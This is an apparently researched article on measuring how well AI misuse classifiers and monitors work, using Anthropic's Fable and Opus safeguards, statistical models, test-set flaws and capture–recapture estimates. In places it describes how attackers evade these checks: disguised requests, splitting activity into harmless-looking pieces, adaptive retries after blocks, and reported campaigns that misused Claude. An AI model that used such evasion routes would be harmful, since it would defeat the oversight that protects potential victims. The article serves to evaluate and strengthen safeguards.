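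Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an old population. Their usual remedy is *standardisation*, which applies each country's death rate for each age group to one fixed population. A developer could make this possible for trigger rates by publishing them separately for coding, security work, general chat and so on. Readers could then apply the rates from both dates to the same mix of uses. This would only help if the categories were fine enough, because the work within a category can change too. For example, a month in which many programmers updated their login systems might produce more triggers under "coding" than a month of web design.

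Trigger rates are also hard to compare between products because the classifiers have different jobs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Opus 5's safeguards fall back less often on cybersecurity than Fable 5's did, and not at all on biology or chemistry. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and chemistry, so it has less reason to block those requests. A trigger rate pooled across subjects would therefore be lower for Opus 5 than for Fable 5 even if their classifiers were equally accurate. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are also still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, although both models allow searches of source code. That difference may reflect a wider safety margin for a more capable model rather than a worse classifier.

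### A higher threshold or a better classifier

If the trigger rate falls by 60% while the traffic stays the same, the classifier may have become better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, or the developer may have raised the score a session needs before the classifier blocks it. The first change would be an improvement, but the second would let more attacks through in exchange for fewer complaints.

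In a simple model, a classifier gives every session a score. The scores of harmless sessions form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful sessions form a bell curve with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. With a threshold of 1.64, the classifier blocks 5% of harmless sessions and 91% of harmful ones.

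The developer can cut the false positive rate to 2% by raising the threshold to 2.05, but the classifier then blocks only 83% of harmful sessions. Alternatively, the developer can retrain the classifier so that harmful sessions score higher on average. If their mean score rises from 3 to 3.41, a threshold of 2.05 still blocks 91% of them. The table applies both changes to the earlier example of 10 million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful.

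| | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Harmful sessions missed | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 5% | 91% | 88 | 500,862 |
| Higher threshold | 2% | 83% | 172 | 200,808 |
| Better separation | 2% | 91% | 88 | 200,892 |

Raising the threshold makes the classifier miss almost twice as many harmful sessions as before, while improving how well it separates harmful sessions from harmless ones adds no misses. The trigger counts after these two changes differ by only 84 in 200,000, so the published reduction would be 60% in both cases.

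Someone who knows both the sensitivity and the false positive rate can tell the two changes apart. In this model, the distance between the two curves is

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. The original classifier has a d′ of 1.36 + 1.64 = 3.0. Raising the threshold gives 0.95 + 2.05, which is again 3.0. The retrained classifier scores 1.36 + 2.05 = 3.41. Engineers developed this measure for radar operators, who had to pick out faint signals from noise, and it stays the same when only the threshold moves.

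Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the scores of harmful sessions probably don't form a single one, because attackers who disguise their requests will get lower scores than those who don't. If the disguised sessions have a mean score of 1.5 instead of 3, the original classifier blocks 44% of them, and the higher threshold reduces that to 29%, a drop of about a third. For undisguised sessions, the same change reduces the share blocked from 91% to 83%.

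Anthropic's biology update in August seems to have combined both kinds of change. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic writes that the classifier became better at "discerning subtle differences" between harmless and dual-use questions, which would be better separation. But Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. The company reported only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The 85% fall in fallbacks helps people with harmless questions, such as those about their blood tests, but readers can't work out from the fallbacks alone how much of the fall came from better separation.

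Anthropic also describes the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as being as robust as those on Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec. If that is true and "robust" includes sensitivity to ordinary harmful requests, a higher threshold can't be the main reason for the 60% fall in cyber blocks. But the fall isn't evidence that the safeguards are equally robust, because lower sensitivity would also reduce blocks.

### Changes in policy and in users

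Fable 5.1 also came with a narrower policy, which allows searches of source code. If 200 of every 500 cyber triggers on Fable 5 came from these searches, allowing them would remove 40% of the triggers without any improvement in accuracy. The developer would then need to remove only 100 of the remaining 300 to reach a total reduction of 60%. The figure of 200 is invented, and Anthropic says only that the policy change explains the reduction "in part".

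A narrower policy also changes what sensitivity means. Once the policy allows searches of source code, the classifier is no longer supposed to block them, so letting them through doesn't lower its sensitivity under Anthropic's definition. Sensitivity does fall if every exchange that would help an intruder counts as harmful, because an intruder with stolen source code can now get help that the old classifier might have blocked. Anthropic may be right that far more defenders than intruders benefit from this, but the benefit would come from the change in policy rather than from a better classifier.

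Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber ability, which on its own would produce more triggers. The 60% is therefore the net result of a narrower policy, a wider margin and any gain in accuracy. That gain could be quite large if it had to outweigh the wider margin, or modest if most of the change came from the narrower policy.

The mix of users also changes, partly in response to the classifier. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. The users who trigger a classifier most often have the strongest reason to leave, and the trigger rate falls when they do.

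Other users may move to versions with fewer restrictions. In September, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was already giving vetted defenders access to some less capable models with reduced safeguards, and it has since expanded. Enterprise customers can also scan their code with Claude Security, a separate product that runs on Mythos. When a security team moves its scanning there, Fable's count no longer includes those sessions. A larger share of the remaining triggers may then be real misuse, so positive predictive value can also rise even though the classifier hasn't changed.

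Departures alone would have to be very large to explain a 60% fall in the trigger rate. Suppose the cyber classifiers trigger in 90% of security sessions and 0.5% of all others, and security sessions are 2% of traffic. About three quarters of the security sessions would have to disappear for the trigger rate to fall by nearly 60%. Departures could plausibly explain a smaller part of the fall, especially over several months.

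Users who stay learn what triggers the classifier, and so do attackers. A programmer whose request fails may describe the task differently next time, or keep a troublesome file out of the conversation. An attacker who gives up and an attacker who finds a wording that works both stop producing triggers, so the trigger rate falls by the same amount in each case. The rate can also rise in the short run, when people or programs retry a blocked request several times and each attempt counts as a new trigger.

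### Comparing two classifiers fairly

Running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic, and then on the same set of harmful exchanges, avoids most of these problems. The first comparison shows how the burden on ordinary users has changed, and the second shows how sensitivity has changed.

For the first, a developer can take a random sample of recorded sessions and let both classifiers judge each one without blocking anything. An invented sample of 10,000 sessions might look like this:

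| | New classifier blocks | New classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier blocks | 150 | 350 |
| Old classifier allows | 50 | 9,450 |

The old classifier triggers in 500 sessions and the new one in 200, again a fall from 5% to 2%. This time the mix of users and the length of sessions can't explain the difference, because both classifiers ran on the same sessions. The table also identifies the 400 sessions on which they disagree. Reviewers can read those and sort the 350 that triggered only the old classifier. If 200 are searches of source code that the new policy allows, the developer can attribute that part of the reduction to the policy change. If some of the other 150 are attempts to write an exploit, the new classifier is missing misuse that the old one caught.

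Such cases will be rare in ordinary traffic, so the second comparison needs a separate set of harmful exchanges. In the bell-curve example, both versions of the change would block 2% of harmless sessions, but out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, one would catch about 828 and the other about 912. The developer can also raise the old classifier's threshold until it blocks 2% of the harmless sample, then see how many harmful exchanges it still catches. If it catches as many as the new classifier, the retraining achieved no more than raising the threshold would have. The developer must judge both classifiers by the same definition of harmful, and so must remove exchanges that the new policy permits or put them in a separate group.

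Recorded sessions have two limits. Fable's classifiers also read what the model writes, and a newer model may respond differently to the same request. After a fallback, the rest of the recording contains Opus 4.8's answers, so it can't show what Fable would have done next or whether a classifier would have stopped it later. A developer could avoid these limits with a live trial, by randomly assigning sessions to the old or new classifier during the same weeks. Both groups would have a similar mix of users, and each session would continue as it normally does. But if the new classifier is worse, some attackers will benefit from it during the trial.

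The sample may also leave some users out. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required all traffic to be retained for 30 days, partly to help find false positives. Since September, it has let eligible business customers use Fable without retention, so their sessions would be missing from a later sample of stored traffic. If those customers do more security work than average, the sample will understate how often the classifier interrupts security work.

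## How well do labelled test sets measure sensitivity?

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to collect exchanges that experts know to be harmful, run the classifier on them and count the blocks. If it blocks 285 of 300, its sensitivity on that set is 95%. The rarity of misuse in real traffic doesn't distort this measurement, because every exchange in the set is harmful. A set of harmless exchanges gives the false positive rate in the same way. But the measured sensitivity applies to real attacks only to the extent that they resemble the exchanges in the set.

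### The tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic reports four such tests in its September system card.

| Test set | Where the exchanges came from | Who labelled them | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful categories | Examples of prohibited and high-risk activities | Not stated | Classifiers "fully saturate" the test |
| Finding vulnerabilities in binaries | User traffic sampled from monitoring probes | A language model | Fuller coverage than Sonnet 5, another Claude model |
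| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | User traffic sampled from monitoring probes | A language model | Fewer blocks than Fable 5, about the same as Opus 5 |
| Defensive coding | Cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | A language model | Far fewer blocks than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 |

A high block rate is good on the tests of harmful categories and binaries, which measure sensitivity, but bad on the tests of source code and defensive coding, which measure false positives.

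A classifier saturates a test when it reaches the top score, beyond which the test can't measure improvement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the score on the harmful categories as 100%. In July Anthropic had run the same kind of test on Opus 5, using examples it had compiled for each harmful category. Opus 5's classifiers came close to Fable 5's coverage, and those of older models outside the Fable line did far worse. The test can therefore distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, although the older safeguards may have done worse partly because they were designed to block a narrower range of requests.

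Neither card's text gives the number of examples or explains how Anthropic chose them. A score of 100% is hard to interpret without those details.

### Blatant and disguised misuse

Disguised requests are harder to catch than blatant ones, so a classifier tested mostly on blatant requests will score higher than its sensitivity to real attackers.

Medical researchers call this *spectrum bias*. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported it in 1978, when they observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, such as those with mild and severe disease. A test that finds nearly every advanced tumour may miss many early ones, so a study of very sick patients will overestimate its sensitivity.

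Police forces have had the same problem with officers trained to recognise people who have taken drugs. *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study that gave volunteers different doses of the same drugs. For every drug tested this way, the officers were worse at spotting people on the lower dose. Yet the results highlighted in the study were for doses three and six times the usual prescription.

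The bell-curve model from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. With its original threshold, that classifier blocked 91% of undisguised harmful sessions and 44% of disguised ones. Its overall sensitivity is the average of those two rates, weighted by how common each kind is. That would be 89% on a test set where one harmful session in 20 is disguised, but 68% in use if half of real misuse is disguised. Adding more examples with the same mix would make the 89% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 68%.

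Tests often perform worse in the general population than in the group in which researchers developed them. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). The change is extreme for a misuse classifier, which goes from a collection of known misuse to traffic in which misuse is very rare.

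Difficulty affects false positives too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one academic benchmark and 26% in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the researchers thought the smaller ones had trouble interpreting advanced chemistry. The result on defensive coding presumably also depends on how advanced the sampled work was. A classifier could allow routine patching and still interrupt a specialist who is analysing a difficult break-in.

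### Who decides what is harmful?

For three of its four test sets, Anthropic had a language model read and grade the traffic. Those grades served as the *reference standard*, the medical term for the more exact test against which a screening test is checked. Anthropic's privacy-preserving aggregation method may have limited how many individual labels its staff could check. The card doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human experts.

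Neither the classifier nor a grader that reads only the transcript can determine whether the user had permission, so both can make the same mistakes. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful exchanges, of which 800 are obvious and 200 are disguised so well that the grader labels them harmless. The table compares the current classifier with an improved one that recognises many of the disguised exchanges.

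| | Current classifier | Improved classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misuse blocked, of 800 | 790 | 790 |
| Disguised misuse blocked, of 200 | 20 | 150 |
| Sensitivity according to the grader | 98.75% | 98.75% |
| True sensitivity | 81% | 94% |
| Correct blocks counted as false positives | 20 | 150 |

When scored against the grader's labels, the improved classifier is no more sensitive than the old one and has 130 more false positives. A developer who trusted those labels would reject the better classifier.

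This problem is less serious when the label describes an activity instead of an intention. A transcript usually shows whether someone is searching a binary or source code, and whether the model is writing an exploit. Fable's policy is to block exploit development for everyone, so the grader doesn't need to know whether the user is a penetration tester or an intruder.

But labels of this kind measure only how well the classifier enforces the policy, so allowing an intruder to search stolen source code doesn't count as a miss. The labels can also be wrong when a user hides the activity itself, for example by spreading it over several requests that each look harmless.

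Label errors affect the defensive-coding test less. The grader had to decide whether each session was purely defensive, and it may have accepted a few in which an intruder posed as a defender. Because intruders are presumably rare, these sessions would hardly change the measured share of defensive sessions that the classifier blocks.

### Samples that a probe has already noticed

Anthropic took its examples of vulnerability finding from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. This is a practical way to find a rare activity among millions of exchanges, but the sample can't include any examples that the probes missed. If Fable's classifiers tend to miss the same kinds of examples, the test will leave out the cases that the classifiers would get wrong.

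One of the police studies had this flaw as well. The researchers included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and whose impairment was apparent on a "cursory exam". The study therefore could not show how often the trained officers would miss a driver whose impairment was hard to see.

The flaw is particularly important for a two-stage system. Suppose the first-stage probe passes on 95% of harmful exchanges, and the second-stage classifier blocks 99% of those it receives. The sensitivity of the whole system is

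0.95 × 0.99 = 94%

Of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the probe misses 50 and the second classifier misses about ten of the rest. If the testers sample only exchanges that the probe has flagged, they will count only the second classifier's misses and measure a sensitivity of 99%. The true miss rate is about 6%, roughly six times what they would report.

Testing each stage separately on all 1,000 exchanges can produce the opposite error, because the second classifier will often miss the same exchanges as the probe. Suppose it would catch 940 of the 950 exchanges that the probe catches, but only 20 of the 50 that the probe misses. The full system then catches 940 exchanges, a sensitivity of 94%. The second classifier's sensitivity on the full set is 96%, and multiplying that by the probe's 95% gives only 91%. This figure is too low because the multiplication counts an exchange twice if both stages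 miss it. To avoid both errors, the developer can run the whole system on the full set and count the final blocks.

*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines a similar problem in cancer screening. It models a trial in which patients take two screening tests in series, with accuracies chosen to resemble those of mammography and magnetic resonance imaging. The second test's apparent sensitivity can be wrong, partly because the trial never establishes every participant's true condition. The size of the error depends on how common the disease is, how many participants have a further elective procedure, and how likely the two tests are to miss the same case.

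Longer chains miss more true cases. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) describes a face detector with 15 stages, each of which must pass at least 99.5% of real faces. In the worst case, the whole chain passes 0.995¹⁵ of them, or about 93%. Engineers accept this loss because the stages' false alarm rates also multiply. If each stage passes at most half of the non-faces that reach it, at most about three in 100,000 get through all 15.

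*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a two-stage design for Google's models in which a probe has two thresholds and only exchanges that score between them go to a language model. The probe flags exchanges above the upper threshold and dismisses those below the lower one by itself, so the system is not a strict chain. Suppose 60% of harmful exchanges score above the upper threshold, 35% fall between the two and 5% fall below the lower one. If the language model catches 99% of those it sees, the system's sensitivity is 60% plus 34.65%, or about 95%. Testing only the language model would again give 99%, because the test would leave out the 5% that the probe dismissed.

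Anthropic's harmful-category test seems to avoid this mistake. The company scored each model "against its own deployed safeguards systems", which suggests the examples had to get past both stages. But its sample of binary searches had already passed through a probe. If that probe resembles the one in Fable's first stage, the result mostly measures the second stage.

### Training on the test

A classifier can also score well because its training data included the test cases or very similar ones. Anthropic built the harmful-category test from two of the four classes of activity that it had trained the classifiers to tell apart, and the system card doesn't explain how Anthropic kept the test examples separate from the training data.

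A test set can overstate sensitivity even after developers remove exact copies of training examples from it. Suppose a developer writes one request for ransomware, has a model reword it ten times, and puts seven versions in the training set and three in the test set. The classifier can recognise the three because they resemble the seven, without having learned anything about ransomware in general. A better method is to put all ten versions in the same set. A stricter one is to have people who have never seen the training data write the test.

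As a related precaution, the Gemini researchers report error rates separately for several kinds of data and kept some kinds out of development altogether. Short harmless exchanges that tend to cause false alarms appear in the training, validation and test sets. Random traffic with long inputs appears only in the test set, so results on it give a fairer idea of how the probe handles material its developers didn't prepare it for.

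A test set can become less useful for measuring sensitivity even if nobody trains on it directly. If a developer runs the same 300 examples after every change, studies each miss and adds similar exchanges to the training data, the score will eventually reach 100%. This is a sensible way to fix known failures, but the score then provides little evidence about failures nobody has found yet.

### What zero misses can rule out

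Suppose none of these problems exists, and a classifier blocks all 300 exchanges in a representative test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share p of harmful exchanges, and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

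(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier catches all 300 independent dangerous cases in a test set, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. This calculation is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper on interpreting treatments with no recorded complications. A developer would need 3,000 independent cases without a miss to lower the limit to 0.1%.

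Test cases are often not independent. A developer may write 30 templates and produce ten variants of each by changing the programming language, the target or the wording. If the classifier recognises one variant, it will probably recognise the other nine, so they add little information. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same template. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 300 cases, ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 300/5.5, or about 55.

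| Test set, with no misses | Effective size | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated exchanges | 300 | 1% |
| 30 templates × 10 variants, correlation 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 templates × 100 variants, correlation 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 30 templates × 10 variants, correlation 1 | 30 | 10% |

Multiplying the number of variants by ten barely improves the limit, so a developer with time to write more examples should write new templates. If the classifier misses nothing, the developer can't estimate the correlation from the results, because there are no misses to check for clustering. A cautious developer would then count each template as one case and accept the limit of 10%.

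Anthropic's test of Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench is a real example of clustering. The benchmark contains 41 flaws, and Anthropic makes ten attempts at each, five in each of two settings. The safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the three misses would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1.9%. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same flaw, the limit would be about 5%. Both limits apply only to exploiting flaws in one browser's JavaScript engine, a very narrow part of what attackers do.

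A single score for many categories leaves the miss rate in each one even less certain. Anthropic's July policy lists nine kinds of prohibited activity and nine of high-risk activity. If a developer divided 300 independent examples evenly among these 18 categories, each would have about 17. A perfect score on 17 examples is compatible with a miss rate of up to 16%. An attacker who needs help with only one kind of activity would care about the miss rate in that category, not the average.

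These limits account only for chance, not for unrepresentative examples, wrong labels or overlap with the training data, which a larger sample doesn't correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of tests of a model's own behaviour that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Uses of a saturated test

Anthropic's perfect score is still good evidence that Fable 5.1's classifiers recognise ordinary examples of the activities they are supposed to block. A classifier with a serious gap, such as an inability to recognise attacks on industrial equipment, would probably have failed some of the examples. The worst explanation for the fall in triggers since Fable 5, that Anthropic stopped blocking whole categories of misuse, is therefore unlikely.

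The same set is useful each time the developer retrains the classifier, to check that the update hasn't broken something that used to work. Engineers call this *regression testing*. If a new version starts to miss 1% of the kinds of exchange in a set of 300 independent cases, the test has a 95% chance of showing at least one miss. If it starts to miss 5%, at least one miss is almost certain. Anthropic ran this kind of check on its retrained biology classifier in August.

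A saturated test is much worse at detecting a small loosening of the classifier. In the bell-curve model, suppose the test contains only very blatant exchanges, whose scores average 6 instead of 3. Raising the threshold from 1.64 to 2.05 would cut the share of disguised sessions that the classifier blocks from 44% to 29%. But the classifier would still have only about a 1% chance of missing any of the 300 test exchanges, so its test result would almost certainly be 100% both before and after the change.

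A classifier that scores perfectly on fixed examples can still fail against an attacker who adapts to each block. According to Mowshowitz's review, an automated attacker that could retry after each block sometimes reached its goal against Fable 5.1.

To make the test informative again, the developer needs examples that the classifier sometimes gets wrong, such as attacks that outside testers have found and misuse that investigators discover in live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses examples like these to compare classifiers that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets every classifier to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and then compares how many attacks from fixed sets of jailbreaks get through. Probes that use little compute performed about as well as classifiers that use much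 more. The test could not have compared them if every system had blocked every attack.

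## How can misuse that the classifier missed be found in live traffic?

A labelled test set contains only misuse that somebody has already found or imagined. To learn what real attackers get past a classifier, the developer has to search the sessions it let through. Reviewing only the triggers can't reveal any misses, though it is much easier. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions, reviewers who read all 500,000 of Classifier A's triggers would find the 800 harmful sessions it stopped, but not the 200 among the 9.5 million sessions it let through. From the triggers alone, they would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, and they would get the same result for a classifier that stopped only eight harmful sessions.

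Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises because doctors are much more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose screening result was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

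Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It scales up the findings in each group to the size of the whole group before comparing them. For a misuse classifier, let B be the number of blocked sessions and U the number let through, and let b and u be the shares of reviewed sessions in each group that turn out to be harmful. Then

sensitivity = Bb / (Bb + Uu)

In the cancer example, the 100 abnormal scans would include about 67 cancers, and the 400 normal scans would include about 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

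The correction works only if, within each group, a harmful session is as likely to be reviewed as a harmless one. The unreviewed results are then called *missing at random*. A random sample meets this condition, but a set of sessions reviewed because a victim complained does not. It contains too many harmful sessions, so the corrected sensitivity would be too low. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes an extension for these cases. It requires the ratio between a harmful session's chance of review and a harmless one's. Researchers usually don't know this ratio, so they try a range of values and get a range of sensitivities.

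Even with a random sample, the correction is unreliable when misses are rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 9.5 million unblocked sessions, they can expect to find 0.2 harmful ones. They have about an 81% chance of finding none, in which case the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, it represents 950 misses, and the estimate falls to 46%. No possible result gives an estimate close to the true 80%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

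### Searching the riskiest sessions first

Reviewers will find more misses if a monitor flags the sessions most likely to contain them. A blocking classifier has to run while the user waits, but a monitor that runs afterwards can take longer and compare many sessions from one account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind for potentially harmful cyber use. The monitor summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for misuse that might be visible only across the whole account.

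Suppose such a monitor scores all 9.5 million unblocked sessions, and the highest-scoring 1% contain 150 of the 200 misses. Reviewers read a random 10,000 sessions from this group and another 10,000 from the rest.

| | Top 1% | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Unblocked sessions | 95,000 | 9,405,000 |
| True number of misses | 150 | 50 |
| Sessions reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misses the reviewers can expect to find | 16 | 0.05 |
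| Misses that each find represents | 9.5 | 940.5 |

The last row contains the *weights*, which are the size of each group divided by the number of sessions reviewed in it. If the reviewers find 16 misses in the top group and none in the rest, the estimated total is

16 × 9.5 + 0 × 940.5 = 152

The estimated sensitivity is 800 out of 952, or 84%. This is fairly close to the true value only because most of the misses were in the group that the monitor picked out.

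Reviewers found no misuse in 10,000 sessions from the larger group, but by the rule of three, the miss rate there could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 2,800 misses among 9.4 million sessions. With that many misses, the classifier's sensitivity would be about 21% instead of 84%. To lower the limit to 200 misses, reviewers would have to read about 141,000 sessions from this group without finding any misuse. At two minutes per session, that would take nearly three people a full year.

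*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to check algorithms that search hospital records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the records of every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the others. In an optional second phase, the researchers use a pilot sample to decide whether to divide the remaining reviews by risk score. In simulations, dividing the reviews this way made the estimates more precise when the misses were concentrated in certain risk groups, but helped little when the score predicted the misses poorly.

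The best way to divide the reviews depends on whether the developer wants to find misses or count them. Tang and colleagues apply a rule that gives more reviews to groups that are large or varied. It would assign about 3,000 of the example's 20,000 reviews to the top 1% and about 17,000 to the rest, because a single find in the larger group changes the estimated total so much. The reviewers would then expect to find five misses instead of 16, but the standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 220 to 180. That is still nearly as large as the 200 misses they are trying to count.

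When reviewers find a miss, they will want to read everything else from the same account. This is a good way to stop an attacker, but only sessions from the original random draw should count toward the estimate. If one randomly sampled miss leads reviewers to 40 more sessions by the same intruder, giving all 41 a weight of 9.5 would count them as about 390 misses.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

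Developers can use *capture–recapture* to estimate how much misuse the classifier missed if they have two separate ways of finding that misuse, such as an offline monitor and a team that investigates suspicious accounts. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose the monitor finds 80 missed sessions and the investigators find 50, with 20 sessions on both lists. The monitor found 20 of the investigators' 50 sessions, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all misses, its 80 finds imply a total of 200. In general, with n₁ and n₂ finds and m in common, the estimate is

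N = n₁n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 110 different sessions, so about 90 misses would remain undiscovered.

This reasoning requires the detectors to be independent, meaning that a session on one list is no more likely than any other miss to be on the other. This condition will probably fail if both detectors read the same transcripts, as with running three classifiers over the same traffic. Suppose neither detector can recognise 100 of the 200 misses. The table compares this case with the independent one.

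| | Independent detectors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| True number of misses | 200 | 200 |
| Found by the monitor | 80 | 80 |
| Found by investigators | 50 | 50 |
| Found by both | 20 | 40 |
| Found by at least one | 110 | 90 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 100 |

When the detectors share a blind spot, they find fewer misses between them but seem to find a larger share. They appear to have found 90 of 100 misses but have actually found 90 of 200. Their finds overlap heavily because both detectors search only the easier half of the misses.

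The same difficulty arises with two methods of searching text. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a keyword search and a search by meaning to find one kind of market in a sample of 2,000. The keyword search flagged 49 markets, the search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. Chapman's formula, a version of the estimate adjusted for small counts, gave a total of about 91. Because the two searches probably tended to find the same markets, the paper uses the result to diagnose what the searches miss rather than as a true total.

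Two lists alone can't show whether they are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. But a third source doesn't solve the problem if it has the same gaps. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When simulated losses affected each record independently, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made losses a fifth more likely for the actions that one of the logs could never show. The interval barely widened, but it contained the true number only 19% of the time, and the output showed no sign of the error.

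Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the investigators ban an account as soon as they find it, the monitor can't flag the misuse that would have followed, and the overlap between the two lists shrinks. The developer can avoid this by having both search the same recorded traffic. The developer must also match entries across the lists accurately, which *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* includes among the conditions for the method. If the monitor lists one of an attacker's accounts and the investigators list another, a campaign that both have found will look like two separate ones.

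When both detectors read transcripts, a shared blind spot is more likely than these other errors. A cautious developer would therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum, provided it has run both detectors on the same traffic and carefully matched the cases they found.

### Planting harmful sessions in live traffic

A developer can also run a *seeded test*, in which its staff send harmful sessions through the live product from test accounts and record which ones the classifier blocks, so they know how many it missed. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags.

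The main purpose of seeded sessions is to check that the deployed system matches the one that passed the laboratory tests. A model may be available through an app, an API and several cloud companies, and a configuration error could leave one route without a working classifier. If that route carried 10% of harmful traffic, the system would miss at least that 10%, even if the classifier scored 100% on every labelled set. Thirty seeded sessions on each route would expose such an error immediately.

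Developers can also use seeded sessions to estimate how much of the misuse that the classifier missed is found by the offline monitor. Suppose a developer places 100 of them among the unblocked sessions, and the monitor finds 80. If the monitor is equally good at finding real misuse, and it found 60 real cases in the same traffic, there were about 75 real cases in total. This is another form of capture–recapture, with the seeded sessions as the marked sample.

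But planted sessions are probably easier to find than real ones. The developer's staff write them from known examples, so they can't represent a kind of misuse that nobody has recognised yet. If the monitor finds 80% of planted sessions but only 20% of real misuse, the 60 real cases it found come from a total of 300, not the 75 we would estimate from the planted sessions.

A test account also differs from an attacker's account. It may lack a payment history and months of ordinary work around the harmful request, which affects a monitor that compares sessions across an account. Because the test must not damage anyone's computers, the model has to attack a simulated target. A long intrusion into a real company's network may produce files and errors that the simulation lacks.

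Reviewers shouldn't know which sessions the developer planted as tests, but the developer must keep a separate record of them. Otherwise it might report its own tests as attacks or count them in its estimate of real misuse.

### Campaigns that came to light

Real cases of misuse are the most direct evidence that safeguards miss some misuse, but what they can show depends partly on how they were found. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts, and announced the case on 13 November.

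The announcement doesn't give the campaign's start date, so readers can't tell how long it ran before Anthropic noticed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that only Anthropic's own monitoring detected the activity. If that monitoring had failed, the campaign might never have appeared in any count of misuse.

Outside security companies can find misuse that the classifier missed, as happened with a campaign against Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. The startup Gambit Security came across the campaign while testing new ways to look for hackers online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit found publicly available evidence, including long conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts.

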